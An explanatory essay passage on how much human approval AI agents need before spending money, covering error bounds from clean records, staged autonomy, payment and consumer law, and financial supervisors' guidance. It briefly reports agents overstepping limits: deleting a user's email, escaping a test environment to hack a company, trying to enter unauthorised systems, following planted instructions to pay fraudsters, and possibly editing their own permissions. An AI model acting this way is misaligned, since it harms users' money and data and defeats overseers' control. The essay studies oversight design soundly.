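The essay suggests finding an agent's level by first running it on a set of tasks without help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user gives it approvals, then advice, and so on until it succeeds. The amount of help it needed determines its level. This seems to confuse the agent's competence with how much say its design gives the user, which the essay is meant to keep separate. An incompetent agent that never asks before acting would fail the unaided test and get a lower level, even though its design gives the user no say.

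A certificate would help a firm choose an agent by showing whether the agent stops for approval when it should, though not how often the agent pays the wrong account.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agent gets a share *p* of payments wrong, and each payment is independent of the others. The chance that *n* payments in a row are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean run, the firm can rule out any error rate that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it can't rule out, the 95% upper bound, satisfies

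(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 250 payments without an error, the upper bound on the agent's error rate is 1.2%, so it could still be getting one payment in 83 wrong. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free payments. Utah's prescription-renewal pilot, covered in a later section, starts with 250 reviewed cases in each class of drug.

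This assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If she catches only a share *d*, a clean record bounds only *p* × *d*, the rate of errors she would catch, and the bound on *p* becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). At a detection rate of one half, the bound after 250 payments doubles to 2.4%. At the 13.6% detection rate that Anthropic measured among its testers, it is almost 9%.

| Clean cases in a row | Bound if reviewers catch every error | If they catch half | If they catch 13.6% |
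|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 51.8% | no useful bound |
| 59 | 5.0% | 9.9% | 36% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) use the same formula to criticise the common rule of promoting an agent after ten clean approvals. An agent that is wrong a quarter of the time could pass that test. They propose that each firm choose the error rate it can tolerate and use it to calculate the number of cases needed, which is 59 for a 5% rate.

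The bound can also be used in the cost rule from the section on approval triggers. If the reviewer never stops a correct payment, a review is worth its cost *c* when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*. A clean record limits *p* × *d* to 3/*n*, so even at that limit, a review isn't worth its cost when the possible loss *L* is below *c* × *n*/3. At €2 a review, 250 clean payments would justify standing authority for losses up to about €167. The furniture maker's €500 limit would need 750 clean payments, and €2,000 would need 3,000.

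The detection rate cancels out because a reviewer who misses most errors provides only weak evidence that the agent is reliable, but also prevents little loss by continuing to review. The firm can then reasonably stop paying for her reviews, but it can't conclude that the agent's payments are safe. It might do better to spend the money on a check that catches more errors.

### Why the real bound is looser

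Taneja and Weber restart the count after every error and put the expected number of approvals before a clean run of 59 at 392. That figure is correct for an agent that is wrong exactly 5% of the time, so such an agent would eventually pass, typically in about a month at 400 payments a month. An agent that is wrong 10% of the time would also pass, after about 5,000 payments on average. The 95% confidence applies to a run chosen in advance and is too high for the first clean run that happens to occur. A firm should fix the number of cases beforehand and keep failed attempts in the record. It can also allow one error, since 93 cases with at most one error give the same assurance about a 5% error rate as 59 with none.

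Payments aren't independent either, since a wrong account number for one supplier affects every payment to that supplier. In the extreme case where each supplier's payments are either all right or all wrong, 250 payments to twelve suppliers count as only twelve independent cases, and the bound rises from 1.2% to 22%.

An agent's record also covers only the kinds of cases it has handled. A record of 250 domestic invoices provides almost no evidence of how the agent will handle its first invoice in a foreign currency, or its first containing a planted instruction. Summer Yue's agent behaved well for weeks on a small inbox before it deleted her email. A firm can keep invoices from new suppliers, in new currencies or for unusual amounts at the approval stage, whatever the agent's overall record.

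Rare, severe errors are harder to rule out. Ruling out one that occurs once in 10,000 payments takes 30,000 payments without it, or more than six years at 400 a month. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* accepts that for some actions, therefore, no local record can ever justify more autonomy, even a perfect one. Taneja and Weber build this limit into their software, which sorts an agent's actions into 33 types and never lets 13 of them, including destructive commands and access to passwords, run without approval. Prescribing drugs that interact fatally or releasing a client's confidential file would presumably belong on any similar list for medicine or law.

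An agent's record describes one combination of model, instructions and surrounding software, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that changing any of them means reassessing whether the agent can act without a preview. In *Soei* (2026), a design for coding agents, the software reruns earlier test cases and reduces the agent's autonomy if its results get worse, for example after a model upgrade. The furniture maker could do the same by having the new model draft payments for last year's invoices and comparing them with what the firm paid. This takes hours instead of months, but it doesn't show how the model would handle invoices unlike last year's.

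Once the bookkeeper stops reviewing a type of payment, the agent's record on those payments stops growing unless somebody checks a sample. Suppose she thoroughly audits 40 of each month's 400 payments. If the agent's error rate jumps to 5%, the first month's sample has about an 87% chance of including a wrong payment. If the rate rises only to 1%, the chance is about 33%. Sampling is therefore good at catching a breakdown but slow to catch a slight decline, and it finds wrong payments only after the money has been sent.

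### How people actually extend autonomy

Few users calculate when to let an agent act without a preview. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one continuous stretch of the agent's work. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

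That reading is plausible, but the figures don't show that the watching works, because Anthropic didn't measure how many errors users caught. About a third of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The users with 750 sessions were also unusual. The analysis covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025 and appeared in the data the following February, so users with that many sessions had averaged about five a day. Claude Code also asks for approval of each action by default, so some of the change may come from people discovering the setting that turns this off.

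Anthropic doubts that the pattern will carry over to other fields. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Interrupting an agent also helps much less when the action is a payment, which may have gone through before anyone reacts. In a separate sample of 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic's customers' agents, Claude classed only 0.8% as irreversible, though Anthropic couldn't always tell real actions from tests. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Anthropic argues from this evidence against rules that would require people to approve every action, but the study supports that argument much better for programming than for bank transfers.

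Pegasus AI Studio, which helps scientists run large computations on shared computers, takes a more cautious approach. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) describe three settings in *Pegasus AI Studio*. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes. At "approve", the default, it can make changes but needs confirmation for the riskier ones. At "autopilot", it would act without confirmation, but they haven't moved any type of action to this setting.

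Thareja and colleagues don't yet have the evidence to let the agent do more on its own. Before letting it resubmit a failed computation, for instance, they would want to know that it can do so reliably without human correction. The software now records each failure, whether the user asked the agent for help, and how the next run ended. It then asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. They had collected no answers when they wrote the paper, and most users so far were the developers and collaborators who already knew the system.

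One of their case studies shows why people might want to go faster, though it is a single success in a case the developers chose themselves. Two attempts to reconstruct the Event Horizon Telescope's black hole images failed because some software packages were missing. With the user's approval, the agent rebuilt the packages and resubmitted the work, and all 55 jobs succeeded less than an hour after the first failure.

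The agent in PegasusAI Studio can read logs and edit files in the user's own project folders without asking. The developers adopted the rule for edits after trying out the system, and they report no error rates to support it. The agent always needs approval to write files elsewhere, because it might otherwise change its own permission settings. The furniture maker should keep the same restriction at every stage so that its agent can't raise its own payment limit.

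### One permission or many

The automatic approval that Anthropic measured in Claude Code covers everything the agent does in a session. Most of the schemes above instead grant permission for one type of action at a time. This is a better use of the evidence, because we can learn little from 750 correct payments about whether the agent can safely change a supplier's bank details.

Letting an agent take harmless types of action without a preview can eliminate most of the interruptions. When Taneja and Weber had an agent install 53 add-ons, their software stopped it 170 times. They calculated that letting ordinary commands run would have removed 145 of those stops, or 85%, while still holding or blocking every severe action. No real user worked under that policy, and installing software isn't much like paying invoices, but the result suggests that a few harmless types may account for most of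 the prompts.

But each type then has a smaller record. If the 400 monthly payments are split evenly among ten types, each gets 40 a month and needs more than six months to reach 250. Broader types reach 250 sooner but mix easy cases with hard ones. Permissions granted separately can also allow harm when combined. Taneja and Weber's software detected none of three test cases in which an agent downloaded a program, made it executable and then ran it, because no single command looked dangerous. An agent with permission to update supplier records and permission to pay known suppliers could likewise put a fraudster's account details in a supplier's record and then pay that account.

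It makes sense to promote an agent one type of action at a time but to demote it according to the cause of the error. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a design for running computer networks that demotes an agent only in the category where its failures exceed a limit. That is appropriate if the agent has misunderstood one supplier's invoices. If it has followed a planted instruction, or if its developer has replaced the model, the problem could affect every type of action, and all of them should require approval again until someone has checked them.

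## What must a customer approve before an agent spends their money?

The furniture maker can choose which of her agent's payments wait for approval, since the money belongs to her firm. When a consumer is buying, banks and shops also have legal duties, some of which amount to a preview. Lawmakers wrote these duties for people who do their own shopping, so the rules don't always fit a purchase by an agent.

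### European rules that predate agents

Suppose a customer in Lyon asks an agent to buy two concert tickets, and it finds a pair for €780. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015), her bank must normally authenticate her with two independent proofs, such as her phone and her fingerprint, before an online payment. Article 97 also requires the bank to "dynamically link the transaction to a specific amount and a specific payee".

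The bank's app shows her €780 and the seller's name, and her approval produces a code that works only for that amount and that seller. If the seller tries to collect €840, the code fails. The code resembles the fingerprint that Wu and colleagues propose for agents, but it covers only the amount and the seller. If the agent has picked Sunday's concert at the same price, both details are still correct and the payment goes through.

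The rule also depends on the customer authenticating the payment herself. An agent can't supply her fingerprint, but one with her password and access to her text messages might be able to enter a one-time code. The bank would then have a valid authentication for a payment she never saw.

Banks may skip the check in some cases that resemble standing authority. One exemption covers online payments of up to €30, within a limit on either their total or their number since the last check. Another covers payments to payees the customer has listed as trusted. If she has let a payee collect money without fixing the amount, Article 76 of the directive allows her a refund afterwards when the charge is more than she could reasonably have expected.

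The EU is replacing these rules. In 2023 the Commission proposed a Payment Services Regulation that keeps the link to payee and amount. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025. The 2015 directive's rule governs payments until the new regulation starts to apply.

Online sellers have separate duties. The e-Commerce Directive of 2000 requires them to let buyers "identify and correct input errors" before placing an order. The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 requires them to display the main features of the purchase and the total price just before the order. The order button must be labelled "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear; otherwise, the consumer isn't bound by the order. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* counts both directives as part of the EU's existing framework for digital contracts.

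The order page is closer to a full preview than the bank's screen because it shows which concert the tickets are for. But if the agent clicks the button, the customer may never see the page. The Consumer Rights Directive requires the consumer to explicitly acknowledge the obligation to pay, and it's unclear whether a click by her agent counts. The mistake could also be hard to undo, because the 14-day right to withdraw from most online purchases under EU law doesn't cover leisure bookings for a specific date.

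### When an authorised agent buys the wrong thing

US law concentrates on who bears the loss after an unauthorised transaction. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. According to a law-firm article on Mondaq, a consumer who gives her bank adequate notice is typically liable for no more than $50 on a credit card and $500 on a debit card. Many card issuers hold customers liable for less.

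The caps apply only to "unauthorised" transactions. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it "without actual authority" and the consumer gets no benefit from it. For credit cards, the test under Regulation Z is whether the user had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". A stranger who buys concert tickets with a stolen card clearly has none of these.

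Suppose an American customer gives an agent her debit card details and tells it to buy two tickets at up to $400 each. It buys two at $390, but the seats are behind a pillar. She gave the agent authority to buy tickets at that price, so the payment looks authorised, and she would have to rely on the seller's refund policy.

If the agent pays $450 a ticket, it has exceeded her limit, but she may still have to pay. Under Regulation E, a consumer who gives someone her card generally can't call that person's transfers unauthorised until she has told the bank to stop accepting them. The regulation's official commentary applies this rule even when a relative or co-worker spends more than she allowed. By analogy, she would owe the full $900.

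The customer could challenge the analogy, because the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. That might not help her, since the bank could reply that she made the payment herself, using the agent as a tool. But the company behind the agent is an organisation, and it may be the one holding her card details.

Her case would be stronger if a planted instruction on a web page had made the agent buy gift cards for a fraudster. She would get no benefit from the gift cards, and under the commentary a transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the customer's payment card through fraud or robbery. But the fraudster would have taken control of the agent without ever having her payment card.

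According to Mondaq, courts have not yet applied agency law, which governs when one person can bind another, to autonomous AI. If they do, a dispute would start with whether the agent acted within its authority. That is easier to decide if the customer approved "up to $400 each" than if they approved "my regular grocery order", which leaves the agent some discretion.

William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a US federal appeals court ruling on Perplexity's shopping agent on Amazon. Based only on the evidence it had, the court treated the agent's visits to Amazon's systems as visits by the user who had instructed it. The case concerned computer-misuse law, so it doesn't settle who pays for a bad purchase, but a bank could use the same reasoning against a customer. Contract law may offer customers some help, because many US states let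 people undo certain mistakes they make when dealing with another party's software.

Proof of the customer's approval also matters to merchants. When a customer disputes a payment, the card issuer usually refunds her first and can then pass the loss to the merchant, unless the merchant can show that she authorised the purchase. Mondaq expects merchants without such proof to use their existing fraud controls to block agents.

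### One purchase with and without the customer

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to supply that proof. It records what the customer approved in cryptographically signed documents called "mandates". The signature shows that a particular key, such as one stored on the customer's phone, was used to sign this exact text, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the text.

If the customer is present, buying the tickets takes four steps:

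1. She asks the agent for two tickets to Saturday's 8 pm show, at up to $400 each.
2. The agent finds a pair, and the seller's software returns a basket with the items and the total price.
3. She checks the basket and approves it on her phone, which creates a Cart Mandate for that purchase.
4. The payment goes ahead, and the mandate remains as evidence if she or the seller later disputes it.

If the tickets go on sale while she is on a plane, she can sign an Intent Mandate before she leaves. It records her instructions and limits, such as the maximum price, her preferred sellers and whether the tickets must be refundable. When the sale opens, the agent picks a basket within those limits. The protocol still produces a Cart Mandate, but this one is based on her earlier instructions, and she doesn't see the basket before the agent pays.

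In the terms used for the furniture maker's agent, the Cart Mandate that she approves herself is a preview with a signed record, and the Intent Mandate is standing authority. They catch different errors:

| What goes wrong | She approves the basket | The agent buys within her limits |
|---|---|---|
| The tickets cost $430 each | She may notice | Software can refuse |
| They cost $390 each, plus a $35 fee each | She may notice the $850 total | Depends on whether her limit includes fees |
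| They are for Sunday | She may notice | Software can refuse if the date is a separate field |
| The band is a tribute act at $60 a ticket | She may notice | Probably goes through |
| The seats are behind a pillar | Only if the basket says so | Probably goes through |
| The agent tries to buy the tickets twice | The second basket needs another approval | Goes through unless the mandate allows only one purchase |
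| The show sells out within minutes | She may answer too late | The agent can buy in time |

Relying on the customer to notice an error is a weak safeguard. In the experiments on reviewers, people caught between 14% and 60% of errors, while a program that compares $430 with $400 is right every time. It would therefore make sense for software to check the limits even when the customer is present, and to show her only baskets that pass. She could then concentrate on the band and the seats, which are harder for software to judge.

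Neither route helps if the limits are wrong. If the agent drafts the Intent Mandate and writes $4,000 instead of $400, the customer has to spot the extra zero before she signs. Once she signs, her signature is good evidence against her in a dispute, although it doesn't show that she read the figure. The mandate therefore needs its own careful preview, showing the most the agent could spend in total.

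Signing an Intent Mandate also doesn't seem enough to meet the European payment rule, which requires an exact amount and a chosen seller. When the customer in Lyon signs one, the exact amount isn't known yet, and the seller may not be either. The payment would have to qualify for an exemption or go through as one that the seller collects under an earlier mandate. Otherwise, her bank would have to contact her on the plane.

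The card networks are working on a different part of the problem, helping shops tell customers' agents from malicious bots. According to Mondaq, Visa's scheme gives agents credentials that banks can verify during a payment, while Mastercard's issues a token that ties a particular agent to a customer's account and to the mandates she has given it. Mastercard's scheme therefore comes closer to recording her consent. Identifying the agent helps guard against impostors, but a properly identified agent can still buy the wrong thing.

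### The EU's proposed choice on first use

In November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would make companies ask consumers how much they want to approve. It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices and add new rules for online markets. The proposal has no legal force yet. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and that the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

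Article 26 covers businesses that offer consumers software able to conclude contracts for them. According to William Fry, the consumer would have to choose one of three settings on first use and could change it at any time:

- confirm every contract the agent proposes
- confirm only contracts that meet criteria the consumer sets, such as a maximum price
- confirm nothing

The second setting lets the customer write her own conditions for when the agent must ask for approval. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) says these conditions could include time limits. According to the Czech trade site CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the agent would have to show key information, including the price and the seller's identity, before asking for confirmation. The company would also have to send the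 customer a lasting record of her choice.

This may not work well. In Yan's experiment with permission rules, people who set their own rules blocked fewer unwanted actions than people who were asked to approve each action. A customer choosing on first use also has no record of the agent's performance, so being able to change the setting later may matter more than the initial choice.

One rule applies even if the customer has chosen to confirm nothing. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the seller, it must disclose this and get her confirmation. This is sensible, and the price and reversibility tests miss these cases. An agent that earns a commission on expensive seats is more likely to make a bad choice for her, and under the cost rule, a higher chance of error makes a review more worthwhile.

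An agent funded by commissions would have to ask about almost every purchase, and frequent requests get people used to clicking "yes". William Fry points out that an agent funded by subscriptions could act alone. It also notes that a shop's own assistant might never be able to buy from the shop's catalogue without asking, because the shop has an obvious interest in selling its products. According to CIOtrends, the law firm Bristows says it is unclear whether a commission that the agent earns only after a completed sale counts as payment for proposing that sale.

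Article 26 doesn't cover financial services, so it would apply to an agent that buys concert tickets but not to one that takes out a loan. The proposal also leaves the validity of contracts to national law. William Fry expects 27 legal systems to decide who bears the loss when an agent misreads an instruction.

### What UK regulators ask about consent

UK regulators have so far relied on existing law. The Mills Review is the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) July 2026 report on how AI could change retail financial services. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) quotes its forecast that people will increasingly delegate to AI applications "that act on their behalf", within agreed limits.

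According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the review recommends that consumers be able to grant agents "bounded, revocable, verifiable authority". AP2's Intent Mandate provides the limits and a record that others can verify. The review also recommends that firms be able to verify both the customer and the agent, and it warns that rival commercial standards may not work together. Firms don't have to follow these recommendations. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA is acting on six of the seven and plans to work with industry on a framework for agents' identity and delegated authority.

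The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) followed on 30 October with *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a statement on how existing law applies to personal agents. The DRCF brings together the FCA and the regulators for competition, data protection and communications. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the DRCF asks businesses to consider how consumers give an agent permission to act, who is responsible if something goes wrong, and how consumers can put it right.

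Like the students who wanted to see an email before it went out, consumers seem to worry more about actions they can't undo. In a survey cited in a separate DRCF report, 66% trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The Paypers reports that firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with a customer's agent, what consents are in place and what the agent is allowed to do. They should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent or made from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liability they would take on. In this account, the FCA leaves these questions to firms and doesn't specify which payments a customer must approve.

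The FCA says it doesn't plan extra regulations for AI, so the binding obligations come from older rules. Authorised firms must follow its Consumer Duty, which requires them to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to give customers the information they need. A company whose agent provides payment services or financial advice may need authorisation, even if it calls itself a technology provider. The FCA says it will use its powers against companies that operate without the authorisation they need.

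A record of the customer's approval may not be enough to satisfy the Consumer Duty. Grant Thornton's *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework* warns that once AI prepares actions and people only approve them, firms could struggle to show that the customer consented and understood.

Meta, which has launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK, changed its consumer terms after talks with the competition regulator, according to The Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). According to the article, an update that reduces human oversight can change the legal analysis even if the product's purpose stays the same. A provider that lets its agent buy without asking the customer may therefore need to reassess its legal position as well as the agent's error record.

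According to Infobae's *El regulador de datos del Reino Unido advirtió a las empresas* (2026), the competition and data protection regulators also suggest that users check how much an agent can do without approval, start with its most limited mode, and find out whether a permission covers one task or lasts indefinitely. The concertgoer could approve each basket herself at first, and later check that the permission she gave before her flight is no longer active.

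## What do financial supervisors ask of firms that use agents?

When a bank runs its own agent, for example to refund customers or pay suppliers, supervisors expect it to control the agent but mostly let it choose which actions must wait for a person's approval. Some older US rules on trading and advertising are stricter, and they apply whether a person or a program does the work.

### The Financial Stability Board's draft

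The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft that came out on 10 June, lists 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms. The tenth is human oversight, and it includes several controls for agents. A firm can:

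- prohibit some actions and require approval for others, such as high-risk actions or steps outside the agent's original scope
- require approval by one person, or by two, for transactions above a certain value
- deny the agent direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the transaction
- limit the data, systems and other agents it can reach until the firm is confident that it can use them safely
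- keep an audit trail of its transactions

The draft gives no amount for the threshold, so each firm has to choose its own. The fourth control is a form of staged autonomy, but there is no test for when a firm has enough evidence to be confident.

The draft also describes several forms of oversight. In "human-in-the-loop" oversight, a person approves every decision, which the FSB says may suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. The FSB associates agents with "human-in-command" oversight, where people decide how much autonomy the system has and set its limits, with approval at checkpoints added. This combination resembles the third stage in the furniture maker's plan, where the agent handles routine payments and asks about exceptions. The FSB also suggests that firms decide in advance what would move an agent from one form of oversight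 to another, such as a fall in its performance.

The draft is more realistic about the quality of human review than much of the guidance for designers. It treats the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight as a misconception. Firms should give reviewers an incentive to review thoroughly. A bank that paid reviewers by the number of payments they cleared would instead encourage them to rush. The people who monitor an agent should also not be the ones who built it.

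The FSB also recommends investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's proposals without changing them. As with Claude Code's users, a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that reviewers are failing to check the proposals, so investigators would need to plant errors or audit approved transactions.

### What the final report changed

The FSB published its final report on 15 October. According to a Reuters story carried by CNA, the FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents because of feedback on the draft, financial firms' growing interest in the technology, and the distinct risks and controls involved. The final version calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

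By then, incidents outside finance had made policymakers more worried. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) includes a case study from finance. A large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files.

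Many firms had little experience with agents when the FSB was writing. Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of financial-sector respondents said they actively used agents. More than half of those, 29% of all respondents, were only running pilots.

A transaction's value can be one of the risk-based triggers, but it shouldn't be the only one. Suppose a bank's agent refunds customers, and the bank requires approval for refunds above $10,000. In this invented example, some smaller refunds deserve more attention than their value suggests:

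| Proposed refund | With only the $10,000 threshold | With risk-based triggers |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 to the card that made the original payment | Waits | Waits |
| $900 to an account added this morning | Goes through | Waits, because the account is new |
| $400, the customer's fifth refund this week | Goes through | Waits, because of the running total |
| $60 on the agent's first day with a new model | Goes through | Waits until the new model has a record |
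| $60 to a known card, with a well-tested model | Goes through | Goes through |

"More intensive" oversight is harder to turn into a rule. It could mean a second approver, more time for each decision, or more actions sent for approval. Sending more actions for approval is the easiest to set up, but it could weaken oversight if the bank doesn't add reviewers. In Anthropic's test, people who had already seen 50 prompts caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands.

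### Why "synthetic employees" went

The FSB's June draft suggested that firms adapt their human resources controls as they use more agents, treating the agents as "synthetic employees". The comparison has some merit, since a new clerk gets an individual login, access to only the systems the job requires, and perhaps a spending limit. Elsewhere, the draft recommends similar controls for agents, including individual identifiers and the minimum permissions needed for each task.

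The final report no longer includes the phrase. Instead, CNA reports, the FSB wants firms to keep in mind that agents "do not reason like humans" and may pursue a goal in unexpected ways.

The new wording points to the main weakness of the comparison. A clerk told to clear the backlog of complaints by Friday will normally understand that this doesn't mean refunding everyone. An agent whose goal is to close complaints might refund everyone, because each refund closes a complaint. The bank could prevent this by limiting refunds in software, but a control designed for clerks might rely on their common sense instead.

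Agents can also change in ways that make a good record less useful. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report's warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change, "especially if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts." A bank would have to reassess an agent when its tools change, whereas a clerk who has handled refunds well for two years will probably cope with a new payment screen.

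Calling agents employees might also blur who is responsible for them. According to the draft, firms and individuals keep ultimate accountability even when machines do most of the monitoring. A bank can dismiss a clerk for misconduct, but somebody at the bank still has to answer for an agent after it is switched off.

### A voluntary text and the industry's reply

The final report isn't binding, since the FSB's decisions create no legal rights or obligations. DIGIT describes its practices as voluntary and flexible, so that firms can adapt them to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risks. A bank that follows them must still obey the laws of the countries where it operates.

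Supervisors may still use the FSB's practices. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, says the practices bring together what major regulators already expect and will probably influence how they supervise firms. It advises firms to compare their own governance with the FSB's framework and to keep a central inventory of their AI. A supervisor who reads the final report could reasonably ask a bank why its agent has no approval triggers, even though the report doesn't require them.

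The industry did not want the text to become a rulebook. The FSB (2026) published replies from banking and insurance associations, AI organisations and others. One came from the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large banks and securities firms through regional trade associations. In its July response, GFMA (2026) broadly agreed with the draft's account of the benefits and risks of AI and welcomed the point that a firm can take a risk by not adopting AI. But it wanted the final report to stay "principles-based, proportionate, and technology-neutral" and opposed turning the practices or case studies into prescriptive requirements.

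GFMA has a good argument against a single threshold for all firms. A $10,000 limit might be sensible for refunds at a small lender, but it would stop nearly every payment at a bank that moves large sums between other banks. However, a requirement that thresholds be "proportionate" gives supervisors little to enforce. One bank could review its agent's payments above $1,000 and a similar bank only those above $1 million, and both could call their thresholds proportionate. Supervisors could compare the two more easily if they asked each bank for the error rates and losses behind its threshold.

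The FSB kept its practices voluntary, as GFMA wanted, but made the section on agents stricter.

### Approving rules instead of payments

One of the FSB's case studies describes a large international bank whose agent looks for new kinds of fraud. The bank already monitored more than 80 million signals a day from payments and digital banking. When the agent finds a suspicious pattern, it assesses how serious it is and proposes a rule for detecting it. The bank's fraud analytics team reviews and approves every new rule before the bank uses it.

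Having staff approve rules is useful because the bank processes millions of payments a day, too many for them to preview individually. Once they approve a rule, the software in effect has standing authority to act automatically on every payment that matches it.

A bad fraud rule can do damage quickly. If a bank handles 5 million payments a day and a new rule wrongly blocks one in a thousand, 5,000 genuine payments fail each day. Reviewers would learn more from a dry run showing which of last week's payments the rule would have blocked than from reading the rule alone. A dry run is much easier for a fraud rule than for a bank transfer, because the bank can test the rule on old payments without affecting customers.

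The FSB reports that the agent helped create or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. It also helped reduce fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period in 2025.

These results are encouraging, but they don't measure the effect of approval. There was no comparison group, and losses could have fallen because criminals moved to other targets or other defences improved. The bank also sends customers thousands of fraud warnings a day. Even if the agent's rules caused the whole reduction, staff approved all of them, so we can't tell how well the agent would have done without review. The published account doesn't include how many proposals staff rejected or edited, or how many genuine payments the approved rules blocked.

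The bank could measure the effect of staff review by saving each rule as the agent first proposed it, then running the original and approved versions on the same payments without letting either block anything. If staff rejected 10 of 100 proposals, and those 10 would have caught $50,000 of fraud but blocked 30,000 genuine payments, the review was probably worthwhile. If staff approved all 100 unchanged, the only direct effect of the review was to delay the rules.

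That delay can also cost customers money. If a new scam takes $20,000 an hour from them and a good rule waits three hours for approval, they lose up to $60,000. A bank might therefore let the agent briefly hold suspicious payments while staff review the rule, since the harm from holding a payment is usually easier to undo than a theft.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Trading can be too fast even for this kind of review. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million because of a software error. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described the incident in detail in its 2013 order against the firm.

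Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent orders to the stock market, but a technician missed one. When trading opened, orders meant for the new code set off an old function on that server. The function, which Knight had stopped using years earlier, no longer detected when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept sending more orders.

In about 45 minutes, the system made more than 4 million trades while handling 212 small customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in another 74 companies, and would have to buy them back.

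A person spending one second on each trade would have needed 46 days without a break to review them all. Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading went wrong, staff tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which set off the old function on those servers as well.

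An automatic limit could have stopped most of this. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but it hadn't connected the limit to software that could block orders. The positions eventually totalled about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady rate, the account would have reached $2 million in less than a second.

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires this kind of protection and, unlike the FSB's practices, is binding. It covers brokers with direct access to a US exchange or a similar trading system. Their controls must block any order that would exceed preset credit or capital limits before it reaches the market, along with apparent mistakes such as duplicate orders or orders with an implausible price or size. The broker generally has to keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, and its chief executive has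 to certify them every year.

The rule was already in force when Knight failed. The SEC found that Knight's controls didn't meet it and imposed a $12 million penalty, in its first case under the rule. The legal duty to have limits didn't protect Knight, because software didn't enforce the firm's $2 million limit, which in this respect was much like an instruction in an agent's prompt.

Knight's software wasn't an AI agent, but the same controls would work for one because they apply to each order regardless of why the software sent it. If an agent can trade through more than one route, every route has to pass through the same limits. People still make an important decision when they set those limits, before the agent trades.

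An order can pass pre-trade limits and still be a mistake. If an agent misreads a news story and tries to buy $1 million of the wrong company's shares, a $2 million limit won't stop the order, but a trader might catch the mistake in a preview. The FSB found little evidence of generative AI trading on its own, but said firms were exploring agents that scan news, generate trading signals and prepare instructions. A trader could approve the instruction, and automatic limits could then check the many small orders that carry it out.

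The FSB also lists a "kill switch", which lets people shut down or restrict a system. It is a useful backup, but somebody has to notice the problem before using it. Knight took on an average of almost $150 million of unwanted positions per minute, so a shutdown after five minutes would still have left it with about $740 million of them.

### Existing US rules for brokers and banks

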